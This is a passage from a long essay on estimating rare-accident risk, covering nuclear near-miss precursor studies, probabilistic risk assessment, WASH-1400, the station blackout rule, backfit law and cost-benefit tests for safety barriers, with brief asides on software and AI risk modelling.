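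Suppose that a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years with no accident but has twenty near misses, each with a score of 1 in 100. The scores add up to 0.2, so the estimated rate is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years. The rule of three gives only an upper limit of about one accident per 330 reactor-years. Analysts can therefore learn much more from the same record by including near misses, as long as the scores are right, and the scores depend on a model of how each near miss could have become an accident.

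### The 1982 study and the dispute over it

In 1978 a committee that had reviewed WASH-1400, the first big reactor risk study, recommended analysing near misses with the same methods. The NRC started a programme to do this the following summer, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published its first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, reviewed 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. Of the 52 most serious, about 38% involved human error.

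*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979* estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the roughly 70 power reactors then in the United States would have had an accident every three to eight years.

Three events accounted for much of this estimate. The Three Mile Island accident, which actually damaged the reactor's core, contributed about half. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned the cables of safety equipment. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, someone dropped a light bulb into a control panel, causing a short circuit that cut power to many of the instruments, and the reactor cooled dangerously fast.

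The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, replied within months that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an NRC memorandum, summarises its reasons. The institute rightly objected that the study had used generic diagrams that did not show each plant's actual equipment and had given operators little credit for improvising. It also thought some of the precursors did not belong on the list.

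Its other reasons were weaker. It counted reactor-years up to 1982 but left out any precursors from 1979 to 1982, which was bound to lower the rate. It also gave credit for repairs utilities had made since the accidents, which are relevant to how safe reactors were in 1982 but not to the study's estimate of their safety in the 1970s.

After the reviews, the NRC's contractors reduced their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The risk assessments that utilities and regulators had published by then averaged about 0.3 per 1,000. Minogue, who directed the NRC's research, argued that the two figures were compatible if one excluded Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that the repairs had worked. But excluding the three worst events would improve almost any record, so it is legitimate only with separate evidence that the repairs worked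 and did more than fix the details of those accidents.

Some of that evidence came from the next two years, 1980 and 1981. Sattison reports that precursors in those years gave a rate of about 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly a fourteenth of the earlier rate. Plants had near misses about as often as before, but the events left more protection in place. But two years is a short period, and only eight of the events were comparable to the worst 52 of the previous decade.

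William Cottrell, the Oak Ridge safety director who had doubted the AEC's cladding limit ten years earlier, wrote a preface to the 1982 study. He warned that its estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high, because it was based on only one real core-damage accident. Minogue considered the programme's most famous result, the overall accident rate, its least reliable, and had more confidence in the list of the fifty or so worst events. The list may also be more useful to a regulator deciding which barriers to require. Failures of feedwater pumps and losses of outside power appear on it repeatedly, and an agency can order better pumps and generators without knowing whether accidents happen once in 300 years or once in 3,000.

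### What the programme finds now

The NRC still scores near misses every year. According to *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts identified ten precursors. They found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began.

Two of the decade's 74 near misses carried about 65% of the total risk, and both began when a plant lost its outside power. The number of near misses is therefore a poor guide to danger. Without those two, the count would have been 72, but the total risk would have been about a third as large.

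Hunter found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors and took this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight were working. That reading is generous because, with so few events, only a large change would stand out clearly from random variation. Emergency diesel generators, which supply power when the grid fails, do deserve attention because they were involved in sixteen precursors in the latest three years, equalling the highest three-year figure on record.

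Comparisons over longer periods are even harder. The number of precursors above the one-in-a-million threshold fell from 33 in 1987 to 5 in 1997, but the NRC changed its selection criteria and models in between. Sattison concluded that nobody should infer an overall trend in risk from the annual reports of those decades.

### Preparing for the last accident

Critics of accident-based rules complain that regulators prepare for the last accident while the next one takes a different course. Fukushima's containments were filled with nitrogen, as the American hydrogen rule requires for that design, but hydrogen leaked into the ordinary air of the surrounding buildings and exploded in three of them. In 1982, Beyea and von Hippel had warned against a society in which we "protect ourselves only after experiencing every variety of disaster".

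Regulators can meet much of this criticism by drawing a more general lesson from an accident. In December 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the NRC to look beyond the details of Three Mile Island and consider broader questions, including whether a large release from one reactor could stop workers from keeping neighbouring reactors safe. This had not happened at Three Mile Island. At Fukushima in 2011, explosions and radiation from one reactor repeatedly interrupted work on the others.

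In the first of its 2012 orders, the NRC took the more general approach and required owners to prepare to lose all alternating current, whatever the cause. A rule based closely on Fukushima would have required higher sea walls, which would be useless against an earthquake, a fire or an inland storm. The order still does not cover every accident, since the next one might begin with the power on.

### When a near miss looks like a success

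People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss, because it ends well. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, somebody noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the fuel was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, asked for new instructions to operators, but the company did not send them out. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock and Wilcox plant. The operators made the same mistake, but their reactor had been running at nearly full power.

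Psychologists have found a similar tendency in experiments. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported in 2008 that people judged a spacecraft project's manager about as favourably when the project had escaped failure by luck as when it had gone well.

A near miss shows that the last barrier worked once. But a barrier that has held in all twenty challenges could still fail up to about 15% of the time, by the rule of three, and twenty challenges show that the plant depends on it far too often. Scoring near misses helps because analysts have to count the protection that remained, so the score doesn't depend on the good outcome.

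A low score can also be falsely reassuring. In June 1980, many control rods at Browns Ferry failed to go fully into the core when operators tried to shut the reactor down. The event scored only about 3 in 10,000, too low for the list of dominant events in 1980–81, mainly because the shutdown system had worked not long before and the fault could have existed only briefly. Minogue still considered it an important precursor because it raised doubts about a system that every reactor relies on.

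### Records of machines that have changed

The rule of three assumes that every trial is alike, but owners modify their plants, train their staff differently and eventually build new designs. The utilities reasonably objected that the record of the 1970s described reactors that had since changed. But if repairs make an old accident misleading, they also make the old accident-free years less relevant, and a company with a new design can't claim the clean record of earlier ones. AI developers have an extreme version of this problem because they replace their models so often.

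Some evidence still applies after these changes. Zirconium reacts with steam in a new reactor as it did in an old one, and a diesel generator of a familiar type should fail about as often in a new building. Minarick and Kukielka found that many of their failure rates for individual safety functions were within a factor of ten of those in WASH-1400, although their overall rate of core damage was far higher. A regulator can therefore apply records of parts and physical processes to a new plant with some confidence, but needs a model of the plant to work out what those records imply for it as a whole.

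## Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) uses records of individual failures and a model of the whole plant to estimate the frequency of rare accidents. A meltdown rate of one in 100,000 years is too low to observe directly, but operators can count how often storms bring down their power lines and how often their generators fail to start. Analysts work out which combinations of these failures would damage the core and calculate how often each combination should occur.

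### The method step by step

1. List the initiating events, which are disturbances that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid. Estimate how often each happens per year.
2. Draw an event tree for each one. The tree starts from the disturbance and branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail. Each path through the tree is called a sequence, and it ends in either a safe shutdown or a damaged core.
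3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system. It works backwards from the failure of the system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that would cause it.
4. Collect data on the parts. If generators have failed in 20 out of 1,000 starts, the estimated probability of failure is 0.02.
5. Model the consequences. For each sequence that damages the core, estimate whether the containment would fail, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and what dose people would receive.
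6. Work out how uncertain the result is, given the uncertainty in the data.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories invented fault trees in the early 1960s to study whether a Minuteman missile could launch by accident. To find the probability of an event, the analyst adds the probabilities of its causes if any one of them is enough to produce it. This is nearly exact when the probabilities are small. If all the causes must occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

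Suppose that a generator fails to start 8 times in 1,000, stops while running 7 times in 1,000 and is under repair 5 times in 1,000. It is then unavailable with probability 0.02. The probability that two such generators are both unavailable for independent reasons is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. If a shared cause such as contaminated fuel disables both with probability 0.0006, the total probability of losing both is 0.001.

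### One sequence from start to finish

Suppose that a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years. Both backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000. The plant can now cool its fuel only for as long as its batteries and water tanks last, and 1 time in 5 the crew fails to restore power before they run out. The rate of core damage is

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 a year. Suppose also that the containment fails in half of these accidents, and that an added barrier would reduce this to a tenth. The event tree then gives these results:

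| What happens after the loss of outside power | Times per million years | With the added barrier |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Both generators fail, but power returns in time | 40 | 40 |
| The core is damaged and the containment holds | 5 | 9 |
| The core is damaged and the containment fails | 5 | 1 |

The barrier reduces large releases from 5 to 1 per million years, although it doesn't prevent any meltdowns. A full assessment repeats this calculation for hundreds or thousands of sequences and adds up the results.

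These inputs are illustrative, but they resemble the figures in Rubin's *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (NRC, 1988). American plants had lost all outside power about once in ten years on average, and a typical emergency generator failed about 2 times in 100. Half of the power losses ended within about half an hour, and 90% ended within three hours.

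To estimate the uncertainty in the result, analysts usually have a computer draw a value for each input from its plausible range, recalculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. Suppose each of the three inputs above could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for this kind of uncertainty, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. The rate of core damage would then be between 1 in 670,000 and 1 in 15,000 a year.

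### WASH-1400

After the Ergen report, the AEC decided to estimate the probability of a severe accident. It chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study. The final version, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. Rasmussen's team modelled two plants, one of each main American reactor type, and used them to represent 100 plants.

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years and that most meltdowns would harm few people. The worst accident it considered would kill about 3,300 people soon after exposure, nearly as many as in the earlier WASH-740 study. Unlike WASH-740, it also estimated the probability of its worst accident, at about one in a billion per reactor-year.

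The most useful finding was that small pipe breaks, losses of power and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had designed their rules around. Small breaks mattered more because small pipes break more often than large ones. If, for example, large pipes broke once in 10,000 years, small ones broke once in 1,000 years, and emergency cooling failed 1 time in 100 in either case, small breaks would melt the core ten times as often, even though each is easier to deal with.

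The report's summary received much more attention than its event trees. The summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from falling meteorites and suggested that accident probabilities were uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

In 1977 the NRC asked a committee under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to review the study. The committee reported in 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that their uncertainties were "greatly understated". It criticised the scarcity of data on some failures, the statistical methods and the treatment of common-cause failures. It also found the study so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check it. But it endorsed event trees and fault trees, and recommended that regulators use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement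 of the study's summary.

Later estimates support the committee. The risk assessments available in 1983 gave an average of about 0.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, which was six times the rate in WASH-1400 and just outside its range. The later assessments covered different plants, so this isn't a strict test, but it suggests that a factor of five was too narrow for a claim about the whole American fleet.

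### Safety goals

An estimated accident rate can't show that a plant is safe enough unless someone has decided what rate is acceptable. In May 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the NRC consider numerical goals, and in 1980 it published a trial set. The NRC adopted its own in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to two risks that people near a plant already face:

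- the risk of prompt death from all other accidents
- the risk of death from cancer due to all other causes.

In the 1980s, other accidents killed about 1 American in 2,000 each year, so the first goal allows a risk of about 1 in 2 million. Cancer killed about 1 in 500, so the second allows about 1 in 500,000. The NRC intended these as goals for its regulations as a whole, not as limits that each plant had to prove it met.

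Both goals concern the risk to individuals, so they leave out some of the harm that people fear most. An accident that forced a city to evacuate for decades could satisfy both, as long as everyone left before receiving a large dose.

The NRC also proposed a guideline that covers such accidents more directly. Under it, a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. Rubin tried to apply the guideline to blackouts but couldn't reach a conclusion. He expected blackouts to damage a core 1.6 times per 100,000 reactor-years after the NRC's new rule took effect, but estimates of the chance that the containment would then fail early ranged from 5% to 90%. The large-release rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 per million reactor-years, which meets the guideline, to 14 per million, which is fourteen times the limit.

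In 1990 the NRC approved an additional goal, for the containment itself, to use in evaluating advanced versions of existing water-cooled reactors. The containment should fail in no more than a tenth of core-damage accidents, a conditional containment failure probability of 0.1. Designers could instead meet an engineering standard that gave comparable protection. Without a separate goal, a designer could offset a weak containment by claiming that meltdowns were extremely rare. The added barrier in the worked sequence just meets the goal.

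### The station blackout rule

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current at a plant, from the grid and from the plant's own emergency generators. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to survive one, although no station blackout had yet melted a core. According to Rubin, American plants had lost all alternating current a few times, but power had returned quickly and without serious consequences. The first station blackout to melt a core was at Fukushima in 2011.

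The existing rules required reliable power supplies on and off the site but did not explicitly address the loss of both. A plant with two generators could therefore meet the single-failure criterion without a plan for both generators failing together.

WASH-1400 had drawn attention to blackouts by finding that they could be an important part of the risk at one of the two plants it studied. Generators also kept failing tests. A licensing appeal board then decided that a blackout at a new reactor at St. Lucie, Florida, with a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, was likely enough to count as a design-basis event. The NRC's commissioners upheld the decision for that reactor but did not extend it to others.

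The NRC's staff then estimated the risk of core damage from blackouts at each of 100 reactors, based on its generators, grid connections and local weather. They assumed every plant could already last two hours without alternating current. They estimated that blackouts would damage a core 4.2 times per 100,000 reactor-years on average, and about 30 times at the worst plants. The rule would reduce the average to 1.6 and the worst to 7. For 125 reactors with 25 years left to run, the chance of at least one such accident would fall from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 20.

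The rule mainly reduces the third number in the worked sequence, the chance that power does not return in time. A plant with larger batteries and more stored water can outlast more power cuts. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, requires a plant to keep its core cooled and its containment intact for a specified time without power. That time depends on four factors: how many backup power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often outside power is likely to fail and how long it would probably take to restore.

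Most plants had to last four or eight hours in a blackout. Rubin gives the example of a plant with a moderate risk of storms and two generators, either of which alone can run the cooling systems. The plant must last four hours if each generator fails at most 25 times in 1,000, and eight hours if each fails between 25 and 50 times. An owner could therefore compensate for a less reliable generator with a bigger battery, unless the generator was so unreliable that the NRC expected the owner to improve it.

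The benefit varied widely between plants. At a plant that needed two of its three generators, each of which failed 1 time in 20, core-damage accidents would fall from 9 per 100,000 years to 0.6. At a plant that needed only one of three more reliable generators, they would fall from 1 per 100,000 years to 0.4.

### Weighing the options

The staff measured the benefit in person-rems, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. For the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, they started from an earlier estimate of 36 million person-rems for the worst kind of release. They took a third of this because the containment would probably hold for some hours in a blackout, then took a quarter of that to count only people within fifty miles, which left about 3 million. The average for all plants was about 2 million. They multiplied each plant's figure by the reduction in its accident rate and by 25 years, and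 the total for the 100 reactors was about 145,000 person-rems.

The estimated cost was $60 million, or $600,000 per reactor. A plant that needed only an assessment, new procedures and training would spend about $350,000, while one that needed major changes might spend $4 million. The staff compared five options:

| Option | The staff's assessment |
|---|---|
| Set a survival time for each plant | About $60 million for 145,000 person-rems; recommended |
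| Set the same time for every plant | Four hours would leave some plants at high risk; eight would cost others more than it was worth |
| Add a generator or an independent cooling system at the plants most at risk | $10–30 million per plant |
| Rely on the industry's voluntary programme | Some benefit, but no plant would have to show that it could survive a blackout for a set time |
| Do nothing more | Blackouts could remain a large part of the risk at many plants |

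The recommended option would avoid about 2,400 person-rems per million dollars spent. At Rubin's benchmark of $1,000 per person-rem, that benefit was worth more than twice the cost. But the staff's estimates ranged from 700 to 5,000, and at the low end, lower doses alone would not cover the rule's cost. The balance improved when the staff included what owners would save by not having to clean up a wrecked plant or buy replacement electricity.

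The staff acknowledged some of the weaknesses. They left out sabotage because it had never caused a total loss of outside power. They relied mostly on test data for the reliability of generators, although generators failed 22 times in 1,000 when plants needed them and only 14 times in 1,000 in tests. Shared faults missing from the model could raise the estimates significantly. The staff therefore used the numbers mainly to compare the importance of different factors, and combined them with engineering judgment.

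Opponents complained that the analysis kept citing documents that cited still other documents, which made it hard to find the basis for a conclusion. The Lewis committee had made a similar complaint about WASH-1400. The complaint is serious because a calculation that outsiders can't check gives a regulator little advantage over "competent judgment".

### Did the rule work?

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) compared these forecasts with what happened. The average rate of core damage from blackouts had fallen by 3.2 per 100,000 reactor-years, more than the 2.6 the staff had expected. But the cost was about $187 million, three times the estimate. Seventy-two plants had made modifications, compared with the 39 the staff had predicted.

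About three-quarters of the money went on extra power supplies, which the staff had not expected owners to buy. The rule averted about 950 person-rems per million dollars, much less than the forecast and slightly below Rubin's benchmark. The NRC still considered the cost reasonable, partly because the new supplies had other benefits for the owners, such as more freedom to take a generator out of service for repairs.

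The improvement in safety is less certain than the cost because it is a calculated figure, which the reviewers took from the plants' own risk assessments. At eight plants, these assessments may have understated the frequency of outside power loss by factors of 2 to 39. Some of the extra power supplies also turned out to depend on the supplies they were meant to replace.

The generators' record is better evidence because people can count failures. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants had generators with an average reliability below 95%. Afterwards, only 3 of 102 did. This shows that one of the inputs to the risk assessment improved, but not how many meltdowns the rule prevented.

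### Removing requirements as well as adding them

Until 1995, American regulators used PRA only to add requirements. In 1988, for example, the NRC asked every owner to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and received 75 studies covering 108 reactors. These assessments also showed that many traditional requirements contributed little to safety. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC said it would use PRA to remove unnecessary requirements too, which made the method more popular with owners.

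That year it also let owners whose containments had passed earlier leak tests repeat the main test once, rather than about three times, every ten years. Analysts had calculated that small leaks added very little to the risk, because most of it came from accidents that broke or bypassed the containment.

A risk model needs to be more complete to justify removing a requirement than to justify adding one. If analysts overlook some accidents, the calculated risk is too low. A new barrier that is worth its cost at the calculated risk should still be worth it at the true risk, provided that it works against the accidents in the model. But an existing barrier that looks useless may protect against accidents the analysts missed. Pessimistic assumptions can offset this bias in some cases, so the burden of proof should depend on how thoroughly the analysts have searched for possible accidents.

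### Missing accidents and linked failures

A PRA assigns a rate of zero to any accident the analysts leave out. Suppose the sequences in a model add up to 1 core-damage accident in 100,000 years, and the analysts have missed a sequence that causes such an accident once in 10,000 years. The true rate is then eleven times the calculated one, and the analysts cannot find the error by collecting more data on the listed sequences.

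Linked failures complicate the assessment even when it includes every sequence. Each number in the worked sequence must be the probability of a failure given everything that has already gone wrong. According to Rubin, severe weather causes most long power cuts, and a storm that brings down the lines can also damage generators and block the roads that repair crews need.

Suppose that a tenth of power losses come from storms like this, and that during storms both generators fail 1 time in 200 and power fails to return in time 9 times in 10. Suppose the averages over all power losses are still 0.001 for both generators failing and 0.2 for power not returning in time. The rate of core damage is then about 2.6 per 100,000 years, instead of the 1 per 100,000 years found by multiplying the averages. A blackout also stops the pumps and fans that protect many containments, so an analyst who uses a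 containment failure rate from accidents with the power on will underestimate the release.

Human behaviour is harder to model than equipment. Analysts can estimate how often a trained operator skips a step in a written procedure, perhaps 1 time in 100. Listing everything a confused crew might do on its own initiative is much harder, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling. Crews also rescue plants in ways that no model includes. During the Browns Ferry fire in 1975, operators used pumps that were not part of the emergency cooling system to keep the core covered with water. Errors in modelling human behaviour can therefore make the risk look too low or too high.

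Software poses a different problem because it does not wear out. A program fails when it receives an input that its programmers did not handle correctly, so maintenance records cannot supply the failure rate that a fault tree would need to treat it like a pump. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting fault trees and event trees to AI, which raises the same difficulty.

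### Rates too low to verify

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, researchers at NASA, argued in the early 1990s that engineers could not use testing to show that software is as reliable as aviation demands. A billion-hour test would take more than 100,000 years with one copy of the program. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten it to about eleven years, but engineers would have to restart the test whenever they changed the program.

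Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, computer scientists in London, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much a clean test should reassure anyone. If a tester begins with no information about the failure rate and a program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another T hours is

t / (t + T)

If testers know only that a program has run for a year without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another year without failing. For a 99% chance, it would need to have already run for 99 years without failing. Testers who know more about the program, such as how its designers checked it, can justify more confidence. But for very low failure rates, nearly all the confidence has to come from that other knowledge, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could measure how much confidence it justified.

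PRA partly avoids this limit by calculating a small probability from larger ones. In the worked sequence, operators across a fleet can check within a few years whether plants lose outside power about once in twenty years and whether generators start as often as the model assumes. They can't check the final rate of 1 in 100,000 this way. That rate also depends on whether the analysts found the important sequences and allowed for the links between failures, which other engineers have to examine.

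### What survives if the numbers are wrong?

Defenders of PRA reply that regulators can learn a great deal from it without believing the final number. An error that affects every sequence equally cancels out when analysts compare them. In the worked sequence, if plants lose outside power ten times as often as the analysts think, large releases happen 50 times per million years without the added barrier and 10 times with it, instead of 5 and 1. The barrier prevents four-fifths of the releases either way.

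The history of WASH-1400 supports this defence. Its overall rate was probably too low, and its stated uncertainty was too small. But it drew attention to small leaks, human error and blackouts when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks, and later accidents showed that all three deserved that attention.

Risk estimates are most reliable for comparisons within one kind of accident. Analysts know much more about generator failures than about large earthquakes, so an error in the earthquake estimate won't necessarily cancel out when they compare the two. A well-understood risk can also rank too high because the model omits a greater one. The calculated benefit of a barrier also depends on its estimated failure rate, which may come from a handful of tests or from expert judgment.

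Even a correct ranking only shows a regulator which barrier to require first, not whether that barrier is worth its cost. If the added barrier costs $1 million a year and a large release does $100 billion of harm, preventing four releases per million years is worth $400,000 a year, which is less than the barrier costs. If accidents are ten times as frequent, the barrier is worth $4 million a year. Its rank is the same in both cases, so the regulator still needs the absolute accident rate, or a legal standard that doesn't depend on that rate.

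## Costs, benefits and the legal standards for requiring a barrier

When the evidence can't show whether a barrier against a rare accident is worth its cost, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator wants a barrier against an accident that might happen once in ten thousand years or once in a million, and nobody can narrow that range. The owner can probably leave the barrier out if the regulator must prove that it is worth its cost, but will probably have to build it if the owner must prove that it isn't. American and British law place this burden differently, and within American law it also varies by hazard.

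### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

The Atomic Energy Act requires reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public but doesn't define "adequate." The hardest disputes concern backfits, which are new requirements that a regulator imposes on a plant it has already approved. Thickening a wall costs little when the plant is still being designed, but once the reactor is operating, it can require shutting the plant for months.

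The AEC adopted its first backfit rule in 1970. According to the NRC history, the AEC reasoned that engineers would keep developing new safety features because nuclear technology was changing so fast, and that it needed to define when it could demand them. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island later found no evidence that anybody had systematically considered whether older plants needed improvement. In 1983 the NRC found that it had imposed new requirements without adequately justifying them, and in 1985 it issued a new backfit rule.

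The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the 1985 rule. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for measures that go further. The 1985 rule had failed to separate these two kinds of measures, so the court sent it back, and the NRC adopted a revised version in 1988.

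Under the 1988 rule, the NRC can impose a backfit regardless of cost if a plant needs it for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements, or if the NRC redefines what counts as adequate. For any other backfit, it must show that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in protection and that this increase justifies the cost. Under this test, the NRC couldn't require a $10,000 alarm that prevents $20,000 of harm. The benefit exceeds the cost, but the gain in safety is too small to be substantial.

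The station blackout rule went beyond adequate protection, so the NRC's staff had to compare its cost with the radiation doses it would avert. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered owners to keep portable pumps and generators as a matter of adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the benefits exceeded the cost. It exempted its order for the gauges in fuel pools from the backfit rule.

The NRC therefore has a lot of freedom to choose which test it must pass. Critics can fairly call this circular, since "adequate" has no numerical definition and ends up meaning whatever the NRC decides to require regardless of cost. But the distinction does prevent the owner of a dangerous old plant from escaping a basic safeguard by showing that the plant is too expensive to fix.

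### Putting a price on radiation

For backfits beyond adequate protection, the benefit calculation has to put radiation doses and dollars on the same scale:

benefit = F × (D × V + L) × Y

Here F is the number of releases the barrier prevents per year, D is the total dose from one release in person-rems, V is the value of avoiding one person-rem, L is the other damage from a release, and Y is the number of years the barrier will be in use.

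The NRC valued a person-rem at $1,000 for about two decades, then raised the figure to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 in its 2022 guidance. It calculated the last figure by multiplying $9 million, the value it puts on preventing one death, by about 0.00058, the estimated chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer.

The added barrier in the worked accident sequence prevented four large releases per million years. Suppose, for illustration, that each release would expose the population to 10 million person-rems and do no other damage. The yearly benefit is

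0.000004 × 10,000,000 × $5,200 = $208,000

or about $4.2 million over twenty years. If the barrier costs $5 million, it narrowly fails the test. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Benefit per year | Benefit over 20 years | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million person-rems per release, no discounting | $208,000 | $4.2 million | No |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | $208,000 | $3.1 million | No |
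| The same, discounted at 7% a year | $208,000 | $2.2 million | No |
| 2 million person-rems, no discounting | $41,600 | $0.8 million | No |
| 36 million person-rems, no discounting | $749,000 | $15.0 million | Yes |
| 10 million person-rems plus $100 billion of other damage, no discounting | $608,000 | $12.2 million | Yes |
| The same, discounted at 7% a year | $608,000 | $6.4 million | Yes |

The 36 million and 2 million person-rems are similar to the figures at the start and end of the NRC's blackout analysis. The fifty-mile limit in that analysis is a convention, but it can determine whether a barrier passes.

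Discounting reduces the value of benefits that come later. At 7% a year, preventing a death twenty years from now counts for about a quarter as much as preventing one today. Economists defend this by arguing that money not spent on the barrier could earn a return and pay for more safety later. The argument is weaker if nobody sets the money aside. In this example, the discount rate matters less than the size of the release and the damage to land.

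Land contamination can outweigh the radiation doses because evacuation prevents doses but creates costs. If everyone leaves a contaminated town in time, the person-rems fall towards zero, but the losses of homes and businesses grow. An analyst who counts only doses would then conclude that a well-planned evacuation makes the barrier almost worthless. The $100 billion in the table is illustrative but not excessive. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and soil storage after Fukushima would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then well over $100 billion.

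All the results in the table also depend on the assumed rate of four releases per million years. If the true rate is forty, the barrier passes in every row.

### Positive train control

Railways have had enough collisions for analysts to estimate the benefit of a barrier from accident records. Positive train control is an active barrier that tracks a train's position and speed, and applies the brakes if the crew is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents but can't issue rules, first recommended automatic train control after a collision at Darien, Connecticut, killed four people in 1969, and repeated the advice for decades. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which can issue rules, studied the idea several times and found it would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent.

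In September 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. Investigators found that the driver had been sending text messages. The following month, Congress required positive train control, an automatic braking system, on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous gases.

The FRA still had to estimate the costs and benefits of the rule implementing the statute. Its 2010 estimates implied that the railways would spend about $20 for every dollar of benefit. It put the costs over twenty years at $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion and the benefits at $440 million to $674 million, depending on the discount rate.

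A rough check supports the FRA's estimate. The safety board has attributed about 300 deaths since 1969, or about six a year, to accidents the system could have prevented. If each life is valued at $6 million, roughly the figure the government used at the time, preventing all six deaths is worth $36 million a year, or $720 million over twenty years before discounting. Preventing injuries and damage to trains adds to this benefit, but not nearly enough to reach $9.5 billion.

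Supporters of the mandate could answer that the record doesn't include the worst possible accident, such as a collision that releases a tank of chlorine in a city. To make up the difference between costs and benefits, the system would have to prevent about $85 billion of harm from such accidents per century, equivalent to a disaster that kills 14,000 people. Such a disaster is physically possible, but anyone who relies on this argument needs evidence that train collisions would cause one about once a century. Opponents could point out that collisions at road crossings kill more than 200 Americans a year, and that some of the money might have saved more people there.

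The railways finished installing the system at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline. The Chatsworth collision had made Congress willing to require it, although the collision hardly changed the estimated accident rate. A legislature can require more safety than a cost-benefit test would support, and an agency must carry out that decision, so the mandate does not show that the barrier was worth its cost.

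### Proving a risk before regulating it

Where Congress hasn't specified the barrier, courts may require an agency to prove more before it acts. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers who had been exposed to much more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level to be safe, so it should set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

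The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1980, in the case usually called *Benzene*. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA must first find that workers face a significant risk at the existing limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would plainly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. OSHA didn't need certainty, he added, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

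OSHA's reasoning resembled one premise of the case for containment, that nobody can show the danger is too unlikely to matter. Stevens read the workplace safety law as requiring more than that. The AEC worked under a different statute, but it would have struggled to meet the same test in 1957, because it could describe an accident that killed thousands of people without having a systematic estimate of how likely one was.

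Stevens's examples also concern the risk to one person, which is a poor measure of a catastrophe. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone in a nearby town. Over a 45-year working life, each resident's risk is about 1 in 22,000, which lies between his two examples. That risk is the same whether the town has ten people or ten thousand, although a regulator has a much stronger reason to protect the larger town.

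The burden of proof only delayed the benzene limit. OSHA estimated the risk and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It could do this because benzene had already made enough people ill for scientists to extrapolate to lower exposures. A regulator of a technology that hasn't yet harmed anyone would have no comparable data to extrapolate from.

### Removing a barrier also needs reasons

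Another Supreme Court decision makes it harder to remove a safety requirement. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required new cars to have passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and seat belts that fasten automatically. By 1981 they planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and people could detach most of these belts and leave them undone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided it could no longer be sure the requirement would save many lives, and cancelled it before it took effect.

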